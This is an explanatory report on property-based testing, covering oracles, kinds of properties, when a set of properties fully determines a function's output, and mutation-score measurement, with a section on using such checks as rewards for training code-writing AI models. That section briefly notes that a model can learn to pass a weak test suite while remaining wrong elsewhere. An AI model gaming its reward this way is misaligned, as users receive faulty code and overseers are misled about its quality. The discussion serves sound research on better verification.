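# Which programming tasks can be checked by properties instead of known answers

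## Testing code without knowing the right answers

Most software tests run a program on a chosen input and compare the output with a correct answer that a programmer worked out by hand. In property-based testing, the programmer instead writes a condition that every correct program must meet, for example that a sorting function returns its items in ascending order, and a tool checks that condition on many randomly generated inputs. Libraries for this exist in most major programming languages, and researchers have begun to use the same kind of check when they train AI models to write code. How useful these checks are depends heavily on the task, because a couple of short conditions rule out every wrong program for some functions, while many wrong programs still meet a long list of true conditions for others.

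Hughes (2020), in *How to Specify It!*, begins a tutorial on the method with a function that reverses a list. The usual test for it fits on one line:

```python
reverse([1, 2, 3]) == [3, 2, 1]
```

That checks a single list. A computer can make up thousands of random lists for next to nothing, so it would be better to write the test for an arbitrary list `xs`:

```python
reverse(xs) == ???
```

What belongs on the right-hand side? Nobody knows `xs` in advance, so nobody can write the answer down. The test could compute the answer, but the code that computes it would itself be a list-reversing function, just as hard to write as the one under test, and a programmer who misunderstood the task the first time may well repeat the mistake. Hughes's way out is to stop mentioning the answer. Reversing a list twice must give back the original:

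```python
reverse(reverse(xs)) == xs
```

If `reverse` is correct, reversing any list twice returns the original list, and 100 random lists passed this test. A version of `reverse` that returns its input unchanged would also pass. Checking that `reverse([1, 2, 3])` returns `[3, 2, 1]` would have caught that bug. The random test covers far more inputs but checks less about each one.

### The oracle problem

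Testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. An oracle can be a stored expected output, a trusted second program or, if nothing better is available, a person reading the screen. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that much software has no oracle, or none that is practical to use. Barr and colleagues note that researchers had by then spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that testers can't use any of this work to determine whether the resulting outputs are right.

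The classic account is Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), which uses "non-testable" for programs that run normally but whose output nobody can readily check. One case, which Barr and colleagues quote, is a program written to find an answer that nobody yet knows.

The problem also occurs in ordinary programs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) gives the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester can check that each link in the reported path exists. But the obvious way to confirm that no shorter path exists is to solve the whole problem again, which nobody can do by hand for a large network.

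### QuickCheck and the general form of a property

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced the approach that became popular. QuickCheck is a testing tool for Haskell, a programming language in which most functions' results depend only on their arguments. The original version was a single module of about 300 lines. Claessen and Hughes described it as a combination of two fairly old ideas, using a specification to check test results and choosing the inputs at random. An earlier system called DAISTS also turned equations into tests, but its users had to supply the inputs. QuickCheck generates them, by default 100 per property.

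Suppose a programmer believes that reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each and joining them in the same order:

```python
reverse(xs + ys) == reverse(xs) + reverse(ys)
```

In an example from Claessen and Hughes, QuickCheck tested the property `reverse (xs ++ ys) == reverse xs ++ reverse ys`, which failed on the first test, with `xs = [2]` and `ys = [-2, 1]`. The function was correct, but the property should have had `reverse ys ++ reverse xs` on the right-hand side. Claessen and Hughes report that the errors they found were divided about evenly among the program, the stated properties, and the code that generated the inputs.

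Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, give the general form. Let $f$ be the program, $X$ the set of its possible inputs and $P$ the property. The claim under test is

$$\forall x \in X:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow P(x, f(x)),$$

or in words: for every valid input $x$, $P(x, f(x))$ holds. The part written $\mathrm{pre}(x)$ is the *precondition*, which says which inputs count as valid. A function that inserts an item into a sorted list, for instance, promises nothing about lists that are out of order. The *generator* is the code that produces random valid inputs. A *counterexample* is a valid input on which $P$ fails. If a test fails on an invalid input, or on a property that the program never promised, the failure is usually a false alarm.

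Random counterexamples tend to be large and messy, so most tools shrink them by searching for a smaller input that still fails. When Hughes tested the deliberately false claim that `reverse(xs) == xs`, the tool almost always reported `[0, 1]`. A failing list needs at least two different elements, and 0 and 1 are the smallest pair of different integers.

The property applies to every valid input, but the test tries only a hundred or so. A wrong program can pass for two reasons. The property may accept its wrong outputs, as the double-reversal property accepts a `reverse` that returns its input unchanged. Or the property would reject them, but the generator never produces an input on which the program goes wrong. Running more tests can help only with the second problem.

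The method has spread well beyond Haskell. Hughes cites a 2019 count of more than 50 reimplementations in 36 programming languages. *Property-Based Testing in Practice*, a 2024 interview study by Goldstein, Cutler and colleagues, reports that Hypothesis, the main Python library, had about 500,000 users in 2021, which was only 4% of Python programmers.

### Five kinds of property

A *postcondition* relates the output of one call to its input. A sorting function must return the items it received, each as often as it received it. In Python, where `Counter` tallies the items of a list, that is

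```python
Counter(sort(xs)) == Counter(xs)
```

An *invariant* is a condition that every output, or every state a program can reach, must meet regardless of the particular input:

```python
is_ascending(sort(xs))
```

Programmers often test a sorting function only by checking that its output is in ascending order. Naziri and colleagues point out that a sort that drops elements would still pass. Such invariants matter most for data structures. A binary search tree stores its keys in a fixed order so that lookups are fast, and every operation must preserve that order. But Hughes notes that an implementation would also preserve it if every operation returned an empty tree. When he planted bugs in binary search trees, he found that some kinds of property caught considerably more of them than others.

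A *round trip* applies an operation and then its inverse, and expects the original value back:

```python
decode(encode(message)) == message
```

Double reversal is a round trip in which the function is its own inverse. Other round-trip tests share its weakness, because an `encode` and a `decode` that both return their input unchanged satisfy the line above.

*Idempotence* means that applying an operation twice gives the same result as applying it once. Cleaning up a file path that is already clean should leave it alone:

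```python
normalize(normalize(path)) == normalize(path)
```

Even properties that seem obviously true are worth testing. Claessen and Hughes had written a function that repeatedly replaces variables in a formula with other terms until none of the variables to be replaced remain. They used QuickCheck to test that a second application changes nothing. The property failed when the replacements formed a cycle, because the function then never finishes, so they had to add a precondition that excludes cycles.

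A *metamorphic relation* is a required relation between the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related in a known way. Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the idea for programs without an oracle, and the shortest-path program shows how it works. In a network where every link runs both ways, the distance from `a` to `b` must equal the distance from `b` to `a`:

```python
distance(graph, a, b) == distance(graph, b, a)
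```

If the two numbers differ, at least one is wrong, even if the right answer is unknown. Chen and colleagues add a second relation: for any point on the reported path, the distances from the start to that point and from there to the end must add up to the total. They wrote a path-finder with an error in the step that updates distances. It returned a plausible path length of 34 on a small example network, but swapping the two ends exposed the error.

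Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, formally define a metamorphic relation as a relation $R(x_1, \dots, x_n, f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n))$ over at least two inputs and their outputs. The tester chooses some of the inputs freely, called *source inputs*, and constructs the rest from them, called *follow-up inputs*. The relation is a necessary condition of correctness, so a violation proves a fault. Passing is only weak evidence of correctness, since a `distance` function that always returned zero would satisfy both shortest-path relations.

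These kinds of properties overlap. Idempotence compares two runs, so it also fits the definition of a metamorphic relation, and Hughes notes that a programmer can often arrive at the same property in more than one way. The names are mainly useful for helping programmers think of what to check in a function.

### Tests that need a second implementation

A property-based testing tool will run any condition that a programmer can express in code, including this one:

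```python
my_sort(xs) == trusted_sort(xs)
```

This is a *differential test*, a comparison with another implementation. It uses random inputs and stores no answers, but it still needs an oracle, `trusted_sort`, which somebody had to supply. The practice is old. Davis and Weyuker, whose work Barr and colleagues describe, proposed checking a program against a pseudo-oracle, a second version that another team writes independently, perhaps in another language. Claessen and Hughes had two programs for deciding whether a set of logical statements contradicts itself, one straightforward and one intricate. Comparing them revealed three bugs, all due to assumptions about the input that Claessen and Hughes had unknowingly made.

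Still, a differential test does not solve the problem Weyuker described, because anyone who has a trusted second implementation can create an ordinary answer key by running it on a thousand inputs and saving the results. *Oracle-free properties*, which include all five kinds above, need neither stored outputs nor a second implementation.

Tests against a simplified model fall on the differential side of the line, though sometimes only just. Hughes checks the search tree against a plain sorted list of its contents. Inserting into the tree and then listing the contents must give the same result as listing the contents first and inserting into the list:

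```python
to_list(insert(k, v, tree)) == list_insert(k, v, to_list(tree))
```

One such line per operation fully specifies the tree's behaviour, but somebody has to write `list_insert` correctly. Hughes first used a library function that keeps duplicate keys, and the test failed although the tree was correct. For complicated software, a model can take a lot of work to write, or can end up too similar to the program it is supposed to check. For very simple functions, the distinction between a postcondition and a model nearly vanishes. The condition `reverse(xs)[i] == xs[len(xs) - 1 - i]`, required at every position `i`, has the form of a postcondition but is also nearly a second reversing function.

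The literature does not always make this distinction. Barr and colleagues count metamorphic relations as partial oracles, and Naziri and colleagues use "oracle" for the check inside any property-based test. This broader usage is a problem only when someone wants to know what a check requires. For example, Naziri and colleagues report that 41% of the oracles in tests written by an AI coding agent compare the output with another run or another implementation. That figure combines checks that need only the program under test with checks that need a second program.

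### Checks as training rewards

A standard way to train AI models to write code is reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, meaning rewards that an automatic check computes. The model writes several programs for the same problem, a computer runs and scores each one, and training makes high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. In the usual scheme, described in *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a program scores 1 if it reproduces every stored expected output and 0 otherwise. Somebody therefore has to produce the expected outputs for every new problem. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that a test suite covers only a fraction of the possible inputs, so a model can learn to pass the suite and stay wrong elsewhere. *When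 the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) observes that a wrong program that passes a weak suite passes it every time, so such errors do not average out. One alternative to stored answers is to treat the majority output of the model's programs as correct, but Xu and colleagues found that programs that matched the majority on every input were still wrong 44% of the time for one model and 52% for a larger one. Properties that can be checked without known answers are attractive because a generator can supply fresh inputs indefinitely and nobody has to work out the correct outputs. Kadam (2026), in *Option-GRPO*, already builds part of a reward this way, deriving property-based tests from a software library's type signatures (the declarations of what kind of value each function takes and returns), with no human-written test cases.

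Programmers can choose when to test with properties. The developers whom Goldstein and colleagues interviewed, all at the trading firm Jane Street, used property-based testing mainly where good properties were especially easy to find. But a reward used in training has to score whatever problems the training set contains. Some will resemble sorting, where the two conditions above leave exactly one possible output for any list of numbers. Others will resemble a function that computes postage. The price should not be negative, and a heavier parcel should not cost less than a lighter one to the same address, but many wrong price lists satisfy both conditions. For which programming tasks, then, are such checks enough?

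## When a set of properties determines the right output

To compare sorting with postage exactly, it helps to ignore the code and treat a program as a function, a table that lists one output for every valid input. Two programs with the same table count as the same function. *FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) describes a tool for improving sets of properties and compares these sets by which functions satisfy them.

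Let $F$ be the set of all functions from valid inputs to possible outputs, $C$ the correct ones among them, and $S(P)$ the functions that satisfy every property in a set $P$ on every valid input.

- $P$ is *sound* if $C \subseteq S(P)$, so that every correct function passes.
- $P$ is *complete* if $S(P) \subseteq C$, so that only correct functions pass.
- The *strength* of $P$ is the number of wrong functions that lie outside $S(P)$.

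Soundness and completeness are each of little use alone. An empty set of properties is sound because every function passes, and a condition that no function can meet is complete. A useful set is sound and as strong as possible, and a set that is both sound and complete accepts exactly the correct functions. These definitions assume that every valid input is checked, so they don't cover errors that a random test misses because its generator never produces an input that exposes them.

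Papers use these terms differently. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses them the same way as this report. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) and *AuXSpec* (2026) swap them, calling a specification "sound" if it lets no wrong output through.

### Counting the functions that remain

There are four lists of two items in which each item is 0 or 1: 00, 01, 10 and 11. A function from these lists to these lists picks one of four outputs for each of four inputs, so there are $4^4 = 256$ such functions. Exactly one of them sorts, by turning 10 into 01 and leaving the other three lists unchanged.

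The property "the output is ascending" allows 00, 01 or 11 as the output for each of the four inputs, so $3^4 = 81$ functions satisfy it, including one that always returns 00. The property "the output is a permutation of the input" requires 00 and 11 to stay the same and allows 01 and 10 each to become either 01 or 10. That leaves $1 \times 2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$ functions: one sorts in ascending order, one sorts in descending order, one swaps the two items and one does nothing. Only the first always gives ascending output, so the two properties together are complete.

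Idempotence is much weaker. An idempotent function leaves some $k$ of the lists alone and sends each of the others to one of those $k$, which gives

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4} \binom{4}{k} k^{4-k} = 4 + 24 + 12 + 1 = 41$$

functions. If the output must also be ascending, the function can't leave 10 alone, so the $k$ unchanged lists must come from the other three, and the count falls to $3 + 12 + 3 = 18$.

It is convenient to express these counts in bits, as $\log_2(256/n)$ when $n$ functions remain. Each bit halves the number of functions, and it takes 8 bits to get from 256 to 1. (This measures strength only for sound properties, since an unsound one would also earn bits for rejecting the correct function.)

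| Properties | Functions left | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ascending | 81 | 1.66 |
| Idempotent | 41 | 2.64 |
| Ascending and idempotent | 18 | 3.83 |
| Permutation | 4 | 6.00 |
| Permutation and idempotent | 3 | 6.42 |
| Ascending and permutation | 1 | 8.00 |

The strength of a set of properties, in bits, can be lower or higher than the sum of its members' separate strengths. Ascending order and idempotence sum to 4.30 bits separately but give only 3.83 together, because they overlap. Of all the functions, 16% are idempotent, compared with 22% of those with ascending output. Ascending order and permutation sum to 7.66 bits separately but give 8 together. Adding idempotence to a set that already contains those two gives no more bits. How much a property adds therefore depends on the rest of the set, and its strength by itself is only its strength as a set with one member.

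The number of properties is also a poor guide to whether they determine the output. Braquehais and Runciman list five true properties of a sorting function: the output is ascending, it has the same length as the input, every value in the input occurs in it, every value missing from the input is missing from it, and it starts with the smallest value. A function that sorts every list correctly except that it turns `[0, 0, 1]` into `[0, 1, 1]` satisfies all five, because none of them requires each value to occur as often in the output as in the input. The two properties in the last row of the table rule this function out.

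That example also shows a limit of counting functions on small inputs. With lists of two items, only the correct function satisfies all five properties, but with three items, some incorrect functions do too. The count also gives every function the same weight, although a programmer is far more likely to write a function that sorts in descending order than one that returns arbitrary outputs. Measurements on realistic errors instead use mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a small deliberate error.

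### Tasks with several right outputs

A list of numbers has only one sorted version, but a network can have several shortest paths between the same two points, and a program may return any of them. In that case $C$ contains many functions, and a complete postcondition must reject every output that isn't allowed. To be sound as well, it must accept every allowed output.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) defines both requirements through the set of intended outputs for each input. When that set has a single member, a computer can look for violations of completeness by taking a known right answer and searching for a different output that also passes. The paper's tool tries random outputs and small changes to the right answer, such as flipping true to false or deleting an item from a list. One task is to decide whether an array is a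 rotated sorted array. A draft postcondition required that if the result is true, the array is sorted and rotated. For the input `[1, 2, 3]` the right answer is true, but the search found that false also passed. A program that always returns false would satisfy this postcondition on every input. The fix is to require that the result is true if and only if the array is sorted and rotated.

People who write specifications for a living make the same mistake. Feng and colleagues found defects in 16 of the 189 reference specifications in one published benchmark and 18 of the 161 in another, and 28 of the 34 defects were postconditions that were too weak. A search of this kind can also miss things. Wang and colleagues tested AI-written specifications on samples of right and wrong outputs, and among those that passed, a program verifier could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. (A failed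 proof doesn't establish a real difference, so some of the rest may be fine.)

A specification can be wrong by accepting incorrect outputs or by rejecting correct ones. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), one model had to specify a task that involved pairing numbers with no common factor greater than 1. Its postcondition checked only that the two numbers in each pair were not both even, so it accepted the pair 3 and 6. On another problem, a different model wrote such a complicated condition that it rejected correct solutions.

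When a task has several right outputs, some comparisons between runs can also fail on correct code. The distance from `a` to `b` must equal the distance from `b` to `a`, but the paths may differ, since a correct program can choose a different tied route in each direction. Hughes tested whether inserting two different keys into a search tree in either order gave the same tree. The test failed on correct code because the trees had different shapes. Their contents were the same, which is all a user needs, so he changed the property to compare contents.

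### Properties that fix a function by induction

On two-item lists, 10 of the 256 functions pass the double-reversal test, including the one that returns its input unchanged. In a smaller example from Braquehais and Runciman, the law `not (not p) == p` also holds for a `not` that returns its argument. Adding the example `not True == False` makes the set of properties complete, because the law then determines the output for the only other input, `False`.

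No finite number of examples can do the same for `reverse`, which has infinitely many inputs. Two laws can:

```python
reverse([x]) == [x]
reverse(xs + ys) == reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)
```

When both lists are empty, the second law requires `reverse([])` to equal itself joined to itself, so `reverse([])` must be empty. Any other list is a first item followed by a shorter list, `[x] + xs`, and the laws require its reversal to be `reverse(xs) + [x]`. Each list's reversal therefore follows from the reversal of a shorter list, so only one function satisfies both laws, even though neither law gives the expected output for any list of more than one item.

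Hughes gives an argument of this form for search trees, and credits the idea to Koen Claessen. The function `union` merges two trees of keys and values, and the first tree's value wins if both contain the same key. Hughes's two laws are:

```python
union(empty, t) == t
to_list(union(insert(k, v, s), t)) == to_list(insert(k, v, union(s, t)))
```

Suppose a function `f` satisfies both laws, as the correct `union` does. If the first tree is empty, both functions return `t`. Otherwise, the first tree is `insert(k, v, s)` for some smaller tree `s`. Assume for induction that `f(s, t)` and `union(s, t)` have the same contents. By the second law, each function's result on the larger tree has the same contents as its result on `s` with `k` and `v` inserted. Inserting the same key and value into trees with equal contents gives trees with equal contents, so the two functions' results on the larger tree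 also have the same contents. By induction, `f` and `union` always return trees with the same contents, though the shapes may differ.

"Write it as `insert(k, v, s)`" assumes that every tree can be built by insertions. But `delete` or `union` might produce tree shapes that no series of insertions can build, and the induction would not cover those trees. Hughes tests for this by listing a tree's entries, each node before its subtrees, inserting them one by one into an empty tree, and requiring exactly the original tree back, including its shape. He has to run this test on trees that `delete` and `union` return, because his random generator builds its trees by insertion and testing those would prove nothing.

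The argument also takes `insert` as given. Braquehais and Runciman's tool reported that one very similar law was apparently enough to determine `merge`, a function that combines two heaps (another tree-like structure):

```python
merge(h, insert(x, g)) == insert(x, merge(h, g))
```

But that library implements `insert` by calling `merge`. The tool tried wrong versions of `merge` while `insert` kept using the correct one. In a real program, if `merge` always returned the empty heap, `insert` would too, and the law would hold.

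### Sufficient completeness

A programmer needs to know when to stop adding properties. The University of Cambridge lecture page *Is a formal specification complete?* raises this question about formal definitions in general, most of which still allow behaviour that the designer knows is wrong. For data types, John Guttag and Jim Horning published a fairly good answer in 1978, called *sufficient completeness*.

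The setting is a data type defined only by equations between its operations. Meyer (2019), in *Are my requirements complete?*, explains it with a point on a line. The operation `new` creates a point at the origin, `move` shifts a point by some distance, and `x` returns its coordinate. There are two axioms:

$$x(\mathrm{new}) = 0, \qquad x(\mathrm{move}(p, m)) = x(p) + m.$$

A specification is sufficiently complete if its axioms determine the value of every query, here every expression that asks for a coordinate. For example, $x(\mathrm{move}(\mathrm{move}(\mathrm{new}, 3), -6))$ becomes $x(\mathrm{move}(\mathrm{new}, 3)) - 6$, then $x(\mathrm{new}) + 3 - 6$, and finally $-3$. Each step removes one operation, so the process always ends in a number. Meyer proves this by induction on the number of parentheses.

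*The Design of Data Type Specifications* (Guttag, Horowitz and Musser, 1976) gives a recipe for writing such axioms. The specifier chooses a few operations, the *constructors*, that can build every value of the type, then writes an axiom for what each remaining operation does to each form a constructor can produce. A stack has two constructors, the empty stack and `push`, and three other operations, `pop`, `top` and a test for emptiness, so it needs six axioms. Hughes's two laws for `union` follow this recipe, with the empty tree and `insert` as constructors. His hidden assumption is the recipe's requirement that the constructors can build every value. Hughes tests this requirement, while Guttag and colleagues prove it for one of their types.

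Sufficient completeness guarantees that the axioms determine an answer to every query, but not that the answer is correct. If the second axiom had a minus sign instead of the plus, it would still determine every coordinate, but nearly all of them would be wrong. If the axioms are sound as well as sufficiently complete, the one answer they allow must be the right one, and the set is complete in the sense defined above, at least for everything a user can learn through queries.

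No algorithm can decide for every specification whether it is sufficiently complete, but Nipkow and Weikum prove in *A Decidability Result about Sufficient-Completeness of Axiomatically Specified Abstract Data Types* that one exists for a restricted class of axioms. *A Coverage Analysis for Safety Property Lists* (2007) presents a method that looks for "forgotten cases", situations in which a list of properties leaves some output unconstrained, and lets the person writing the list mark cases left open on purpose. Neither method can find a requirement that nobody wrote down. Meyer concedes that checking whether a specification contains everything people want would require a fuller description of what they want, which would be open to the same doubt.

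### Ties, side effects and running time

Sorting is the standard example of a complete set of properties, and even there completeness depends on what exactly the task is. Suppose the items are people and the program must sort them by age:

```python
[("Ana", 30), ("Ben", 25), ("Cy", 30)]
```

Ben comes first, but Ana and Cy can follow in either order, and both results are ascending permutations of the input. With ten people of the same age there are 3,628,800 such results. If the task allows any order among ties, the two properties are still complete. If it asks for a *stable* sort, which keeps tied items in their original order, the set needs a third property, that people of the same age appear in the output in the same order as in the input. Adding this property when the task doesn't ask for it would reject correct programs. Two of the 188 specifications that Feng and colleagues generated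 had this type of fault, imposing constraints that the task never stated, such as a rule for breaking ties, so that only one output would pass.

A second difficulty is that programs can do more than return an output. Consider this one:

```python
def sort(xs):
    xs.clear()
    return xs
```

Suppose a sorting function deletes everything in the list it receives and returns the empty list. Mathematically, it is ruled out by the two properties that the output is in ascending order and has the same elements as the input. But it can pass a test of both. The empty list is in ascending order, and the check `Counter(sort(xs)) == Counter(xs)` succeeds because Python evaluates the left side first, which empties `xs` before the right side is evaluated. The function fails the test only if the test saves a copy of the input before the call and compares the output with that copy.

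The definitions don't cover running time. A program that tries every ordering of a list until it finds an ascending one computes the same function as a fast sort, so no property of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two. *AuXSpec* deliberately leaves out resource limits when it judges a specification. Feng and colleagues found no such limits in the two benchmarks they examined, so they built a new set of 50 problems, each with a target running time. A tester can treat the time taken, or the number of comparisons, as part of the output and put a limit on it. Some limit is necessary anyway, because a program that never finishes returns nothing to check.

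### Complete properties that repeat the program

Writing a set of properties that determines every output can be easier than writing the program, with fewer opportunities for error, because the properties don't have to include a practical method of finding the output. If a computer can check the properties, they already yield a program that tries possible outputs until one passes, but for a list of 20 different numbers that program might have to try about 2.4 quintillion orderings. Most of the difficulty of writing a fast sort is in finding a faster method, which the conditions "ascending" and "permutation" don't provide.

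Other complete sets do contain a method:

```python
sort([]) == []
sort([x] + xs) == insert(x, sort(xs))
```

Here `insert` puts an item into its place in a sorted list. The two laws determine `sort` by induction, and both are necessary. Braquehais and Runciman point out that the second law alone also holds for a function that sorts correctly and then appends the largest possible value to every result. Read as definitions, though, the two laws are insertion sort. Guttag and colleagues accept that their own axioms are also programs in this sense, and advise readers to interpret them as recursive functions. Under their axiom for the front item of a queue, the search starts at the back, which would be slow in a real program. They answer that the axiom only has to describe what the operation does.

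Whether such a property is still worth testing depends on the program. A fast sort that splits the list around a chosen value can have a bug in the splitting that the two lines above don't share. But if the program under test is an insertion sort that uses the same `insert`, and `insert` drops duplicates, then both sides of the second law drop the same duplicates. The test passes because the laws, though as complete as before, are no longer independent of the code.

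Strength measures what a property rejects if it is right, and independence makes it less likely to be wrong in the same way as the program. F# for Fun and Profit's *Choosing properties in practice, part 2* compares two converters to Roman numerals. One writes a row of I's and repeatedly replaces groups of letters, and the other works digit by digit. They agree on every number from 1 to 3,999, but at 4,000 one returns `MMMM` and the other `M?`. This differential test can reveal the problem only because the two converters use different methods.

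A specification derived from the code is the least independent kind. Huang and colleagues train a model to write specifications for existing programs, and they measure completeness against what the program does. One of their programs returns the largest number in an array, or -1 if the array is empty, so a complete specification must include the -1. That is appropriate for describing the code, but it would not show that the person who ordered the program wanted an error message for empty arrays.

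A programmer's misunderstanding of the task can affect both the program and the properties used to test it, even if the two share no code. A programmer who believes that the customer wants the highest number first will write a descending sort and then test that its output is descending and a permutation of the input. Those two properties fully determine the output, but for the wrong task, so the program will pass on a million random lists. A single example from the customer, such as `sort([2, 1]) == [1, 2]`, would fail.

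## Measuring how many wrong programs the properties reject

Counting the functions worked for lists of two items, but lists of ten items, each 0 or 1, have 1,024 possible inputs and $1024^{1024}$ functions, a number with 3,083 digits. Most real programs accept far more inputs than that. Researchers therefore estimate strength by collecting a sample of wrong programs, running the properties on them and reporting the share rejected.

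### The mutation score

The usual way to get wrong programs is to make small changes to a correct one. Ba, Jiang and Rigger (2026), in *Metamorphic Coverage*, use a function that returns the distance between two numbers as an example. A correct version is

```python
def difference(x, y):
    if x > y:
        return x - y
    else:
        return y - x
```

They consider two metamorphic relations. Swapping the numbers must not change the result, and neither must adding the same constant to both. A third property, that the result is never negative, is easy to add:

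```python
difference(x, y) == difference(y, x)
difference(x, y) == difference(x + c, y + c)
difference(x, y) >= 0
```

Here are five mutants, each with one change, and the verdict of each property on enough random integers:

| Change | Swap | Shift | Not negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| `x > y` becomes `x >= y` | passes | passes | passes |
| `x > y` becomes `x < y` | passes | passes | rejected |
| `x - y` becomes `x + y` | rejected | rejected | rejected |
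| `y - x` becomes `y + x` | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| `y - x` becomes `y - x + 1` | rejected | passes | passes |

The first mutant isn't wrong. It takes a different branch only when the two numbers are equal, and then both branches return 0. Testers call this an *equivalent mutant* and leave it out. The *mutation score* is the share of the others that the properties reject:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{mutants rejected}}{\text{all mutants} - \text{equivalent mutants}}.$$

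The swap property rejects 3 of the 4 wrong programs, the shift property rejects 2, and the "not negative" property rejects 3. Swap and shift together still reject only 3, because swap already rejects both programs that shift rejects. Swap and "not negative" together reject all 4.

The properties are incomplete even with shift added. A programmer who confuses the absolute difference with the squared difference might write `(x - y) ** 2`, which satisfies all three properties. The score doesn't reflect this error because none of the five mutants contains it.

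Before computing a score, a tester has to check that the original program satisfies the properties. Ba and colleagues tried to score two published testing methods that raised many false alarms. Both scored 100%, which is meaningless because a property that rejects every program also rejects every mutant.

Removing equivalent mutants is harder, because no algorithm can identify all of them. *Property-Based Mutation Testing* (2023) notes that the same is true of the larger class of mutants that differ from the original only in ways that don't matter to the property being tested. A common shortcut is to keep only mutants that fail at least one existing test. That removes every equivalent mutant, but it also removes every wrong program that the existing tests miss. Those are probably the subtler ones, so the score is likely to be too high. Other researchers skip this step and divide by all mutants,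 which would give the swap property 60% instead of 75%. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), one suite of property-based tests rejects 12 mutants, which is 26% or 41% depending on the convention for counting the denominator.

The last step is to run the properties. A mutant can survive because the property accepts its wrong outputs or because the generator never produces an input that exposes them. *Etna* (2026) describes a platform for comparing generators. Its designers write the mutants by hand and make sure that each one violates the property, so a test can miss a mutant only because of the generator. To measure the properties instead, a tester can run enough inputs that the generator rarely matters, and often this doesn't take many. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python* (Ravi and Coblenz, 2025), 76% of the mutants that the tests ever caught failed within the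 first 20 random inputs.

All of this requires a correct program to mutate. The properties may be oracle-free, but measuring their strength this way is not.

### Eight buggy search trees

Hughes wrote eight wrong versions of his search-tree library by hand and ran every property on each. Three of the bugs are in `insert`, two in `delete` and three in `union`. The most blatant is an `insert` that discards the existing tree and returns a new one with a single entry. One of the subtler bugs is a `union` that is correct except that it doesn't always keep the first tree's value when both trees contain the same key.

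| Kind of property | Bugs caught, of 8 | Mean tests to failure |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | 3 | not reported |
| Postconditions | 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic relations | 8 | 56 |
| Model-based properties | 8 | 5.8 |

The invariants missed five of the eight bugs because they check only the order of the keys, not the contents. The postconditions as a group caught all eight, as did the metamorphic relations and the model-based properties.

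Individual properties did less well. One metamorphic relation requires that inserting one key and deleting a different one give the same contents in either order. It misses the `insert` that throws away the tree, because both orders then return the same single entry. Preconditions also weaken properties. When Hughes required that inserting two different keys in either order give the same contents, one buggy version failed. When he also specified the result for equal keys, three failed. The precondition had excluded the cases that two of the bugs affected.

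Hughes needed 16 metamorphic relations but only five model-based properties. However, the model-based properties are differential tests, and none of the oracle-free groups was both as small and as fast.

To measure speed, Hughes left out one bug that made the generator produce invalid trees. For each remaining bug and each property that detects it, he searched for a counterexample 1,000 times with different random seeds. The averages in the table hide a wide range. The slowest metamorphic relation needed 714 tests on average to expose one bug. If every test has the same chance of exposing it, the default run of 100 tests would do so only about 13% of the time:

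$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{714}\right)^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

Two logically equivalent properties can differ in how quickly they find a bug. For one bug in `union`, the postcondition needed 50 tests on average and the model-based property needed 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the merged tree, so it often misses the wrong entry, while the model-based property compares the tree's entire contents.

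Eight bugs are a small sample, and Hughes wrote both the bugs and the properties. Even if he had drawn the bugs at random from all programming mistakes, a group of properties that rejects only 70% of those mistakes would catch all eight about 6% of the time ($0.7^8 \approx 0.058$). The experiment is better evidence about which kinds of property fail, and why, than about the percentages.

### Scoring postconditions that language models write

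Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues applied the same idea to a larger sample in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023). In their task, which they call *nl2postcond*, a model reads an English description of a function and writes a postcondition in code. They score the postcondition in two ways.

- A postcondition is *test-set correct* if a reference program satisfies it on every test input. This approximates soundness.
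- Its *bug-completeness score* is the share of wrong programs that violate it on at least one test input. A postcondition that rejects all of them is *bug-complete*.

Endres and colleagues generated the wrong programs with GPT-3.5 instead of making small edits to the reference program. They argue that such edits miss errors further from the correct code, such as a different kind of loop or the wrong library function. They asked the model for 200 solutions to each problem and kept those that failed a test. Some problems yielded few failures, so they also asked for 200 solutions with a deliberate error. After they removed duplicates, the median problem had 55 wrong programs.

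The problems were the 164 short Python exercises in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, with an extended set of tests. GPT-4 wrote ten postconditions per problem from the English description alone. When the prompt asked it to capture just one aspect of the function, at least one of the ten was correct for 158 problems, but at least one was bug-complete for only 43. Without that instruction, the numbers were 144 and 101. Asking for one aspect made the postconditions correct more often but much weaker. For example, one exercise is to replace spaces in a text with underscores, and runs of more than two spaces with a hyphen. When asked for one aspect, GPT-4 wrote the condition that the result contains no spaces, which is correct but accepts a program that returns an empty string for every input. Without that instruction, it tried to write the full rule and got it wrong.

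Endres and colleagues then used 525 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java projects. A postcondition counted as catching a bug if it passed all tests on the repaired code and failed at least one on the buggy code. Postconditions written by GPT-4 and StarChat, a smaller open model, together caught 64 bugs, or 12%. One was in a function that wraps text to a given width but sometimes produced lines that were too long. GPT-4's postcondition only required that no line be longer than the width. Many wrong text-wrapping functions would satisfy that condition, but this one violated it.

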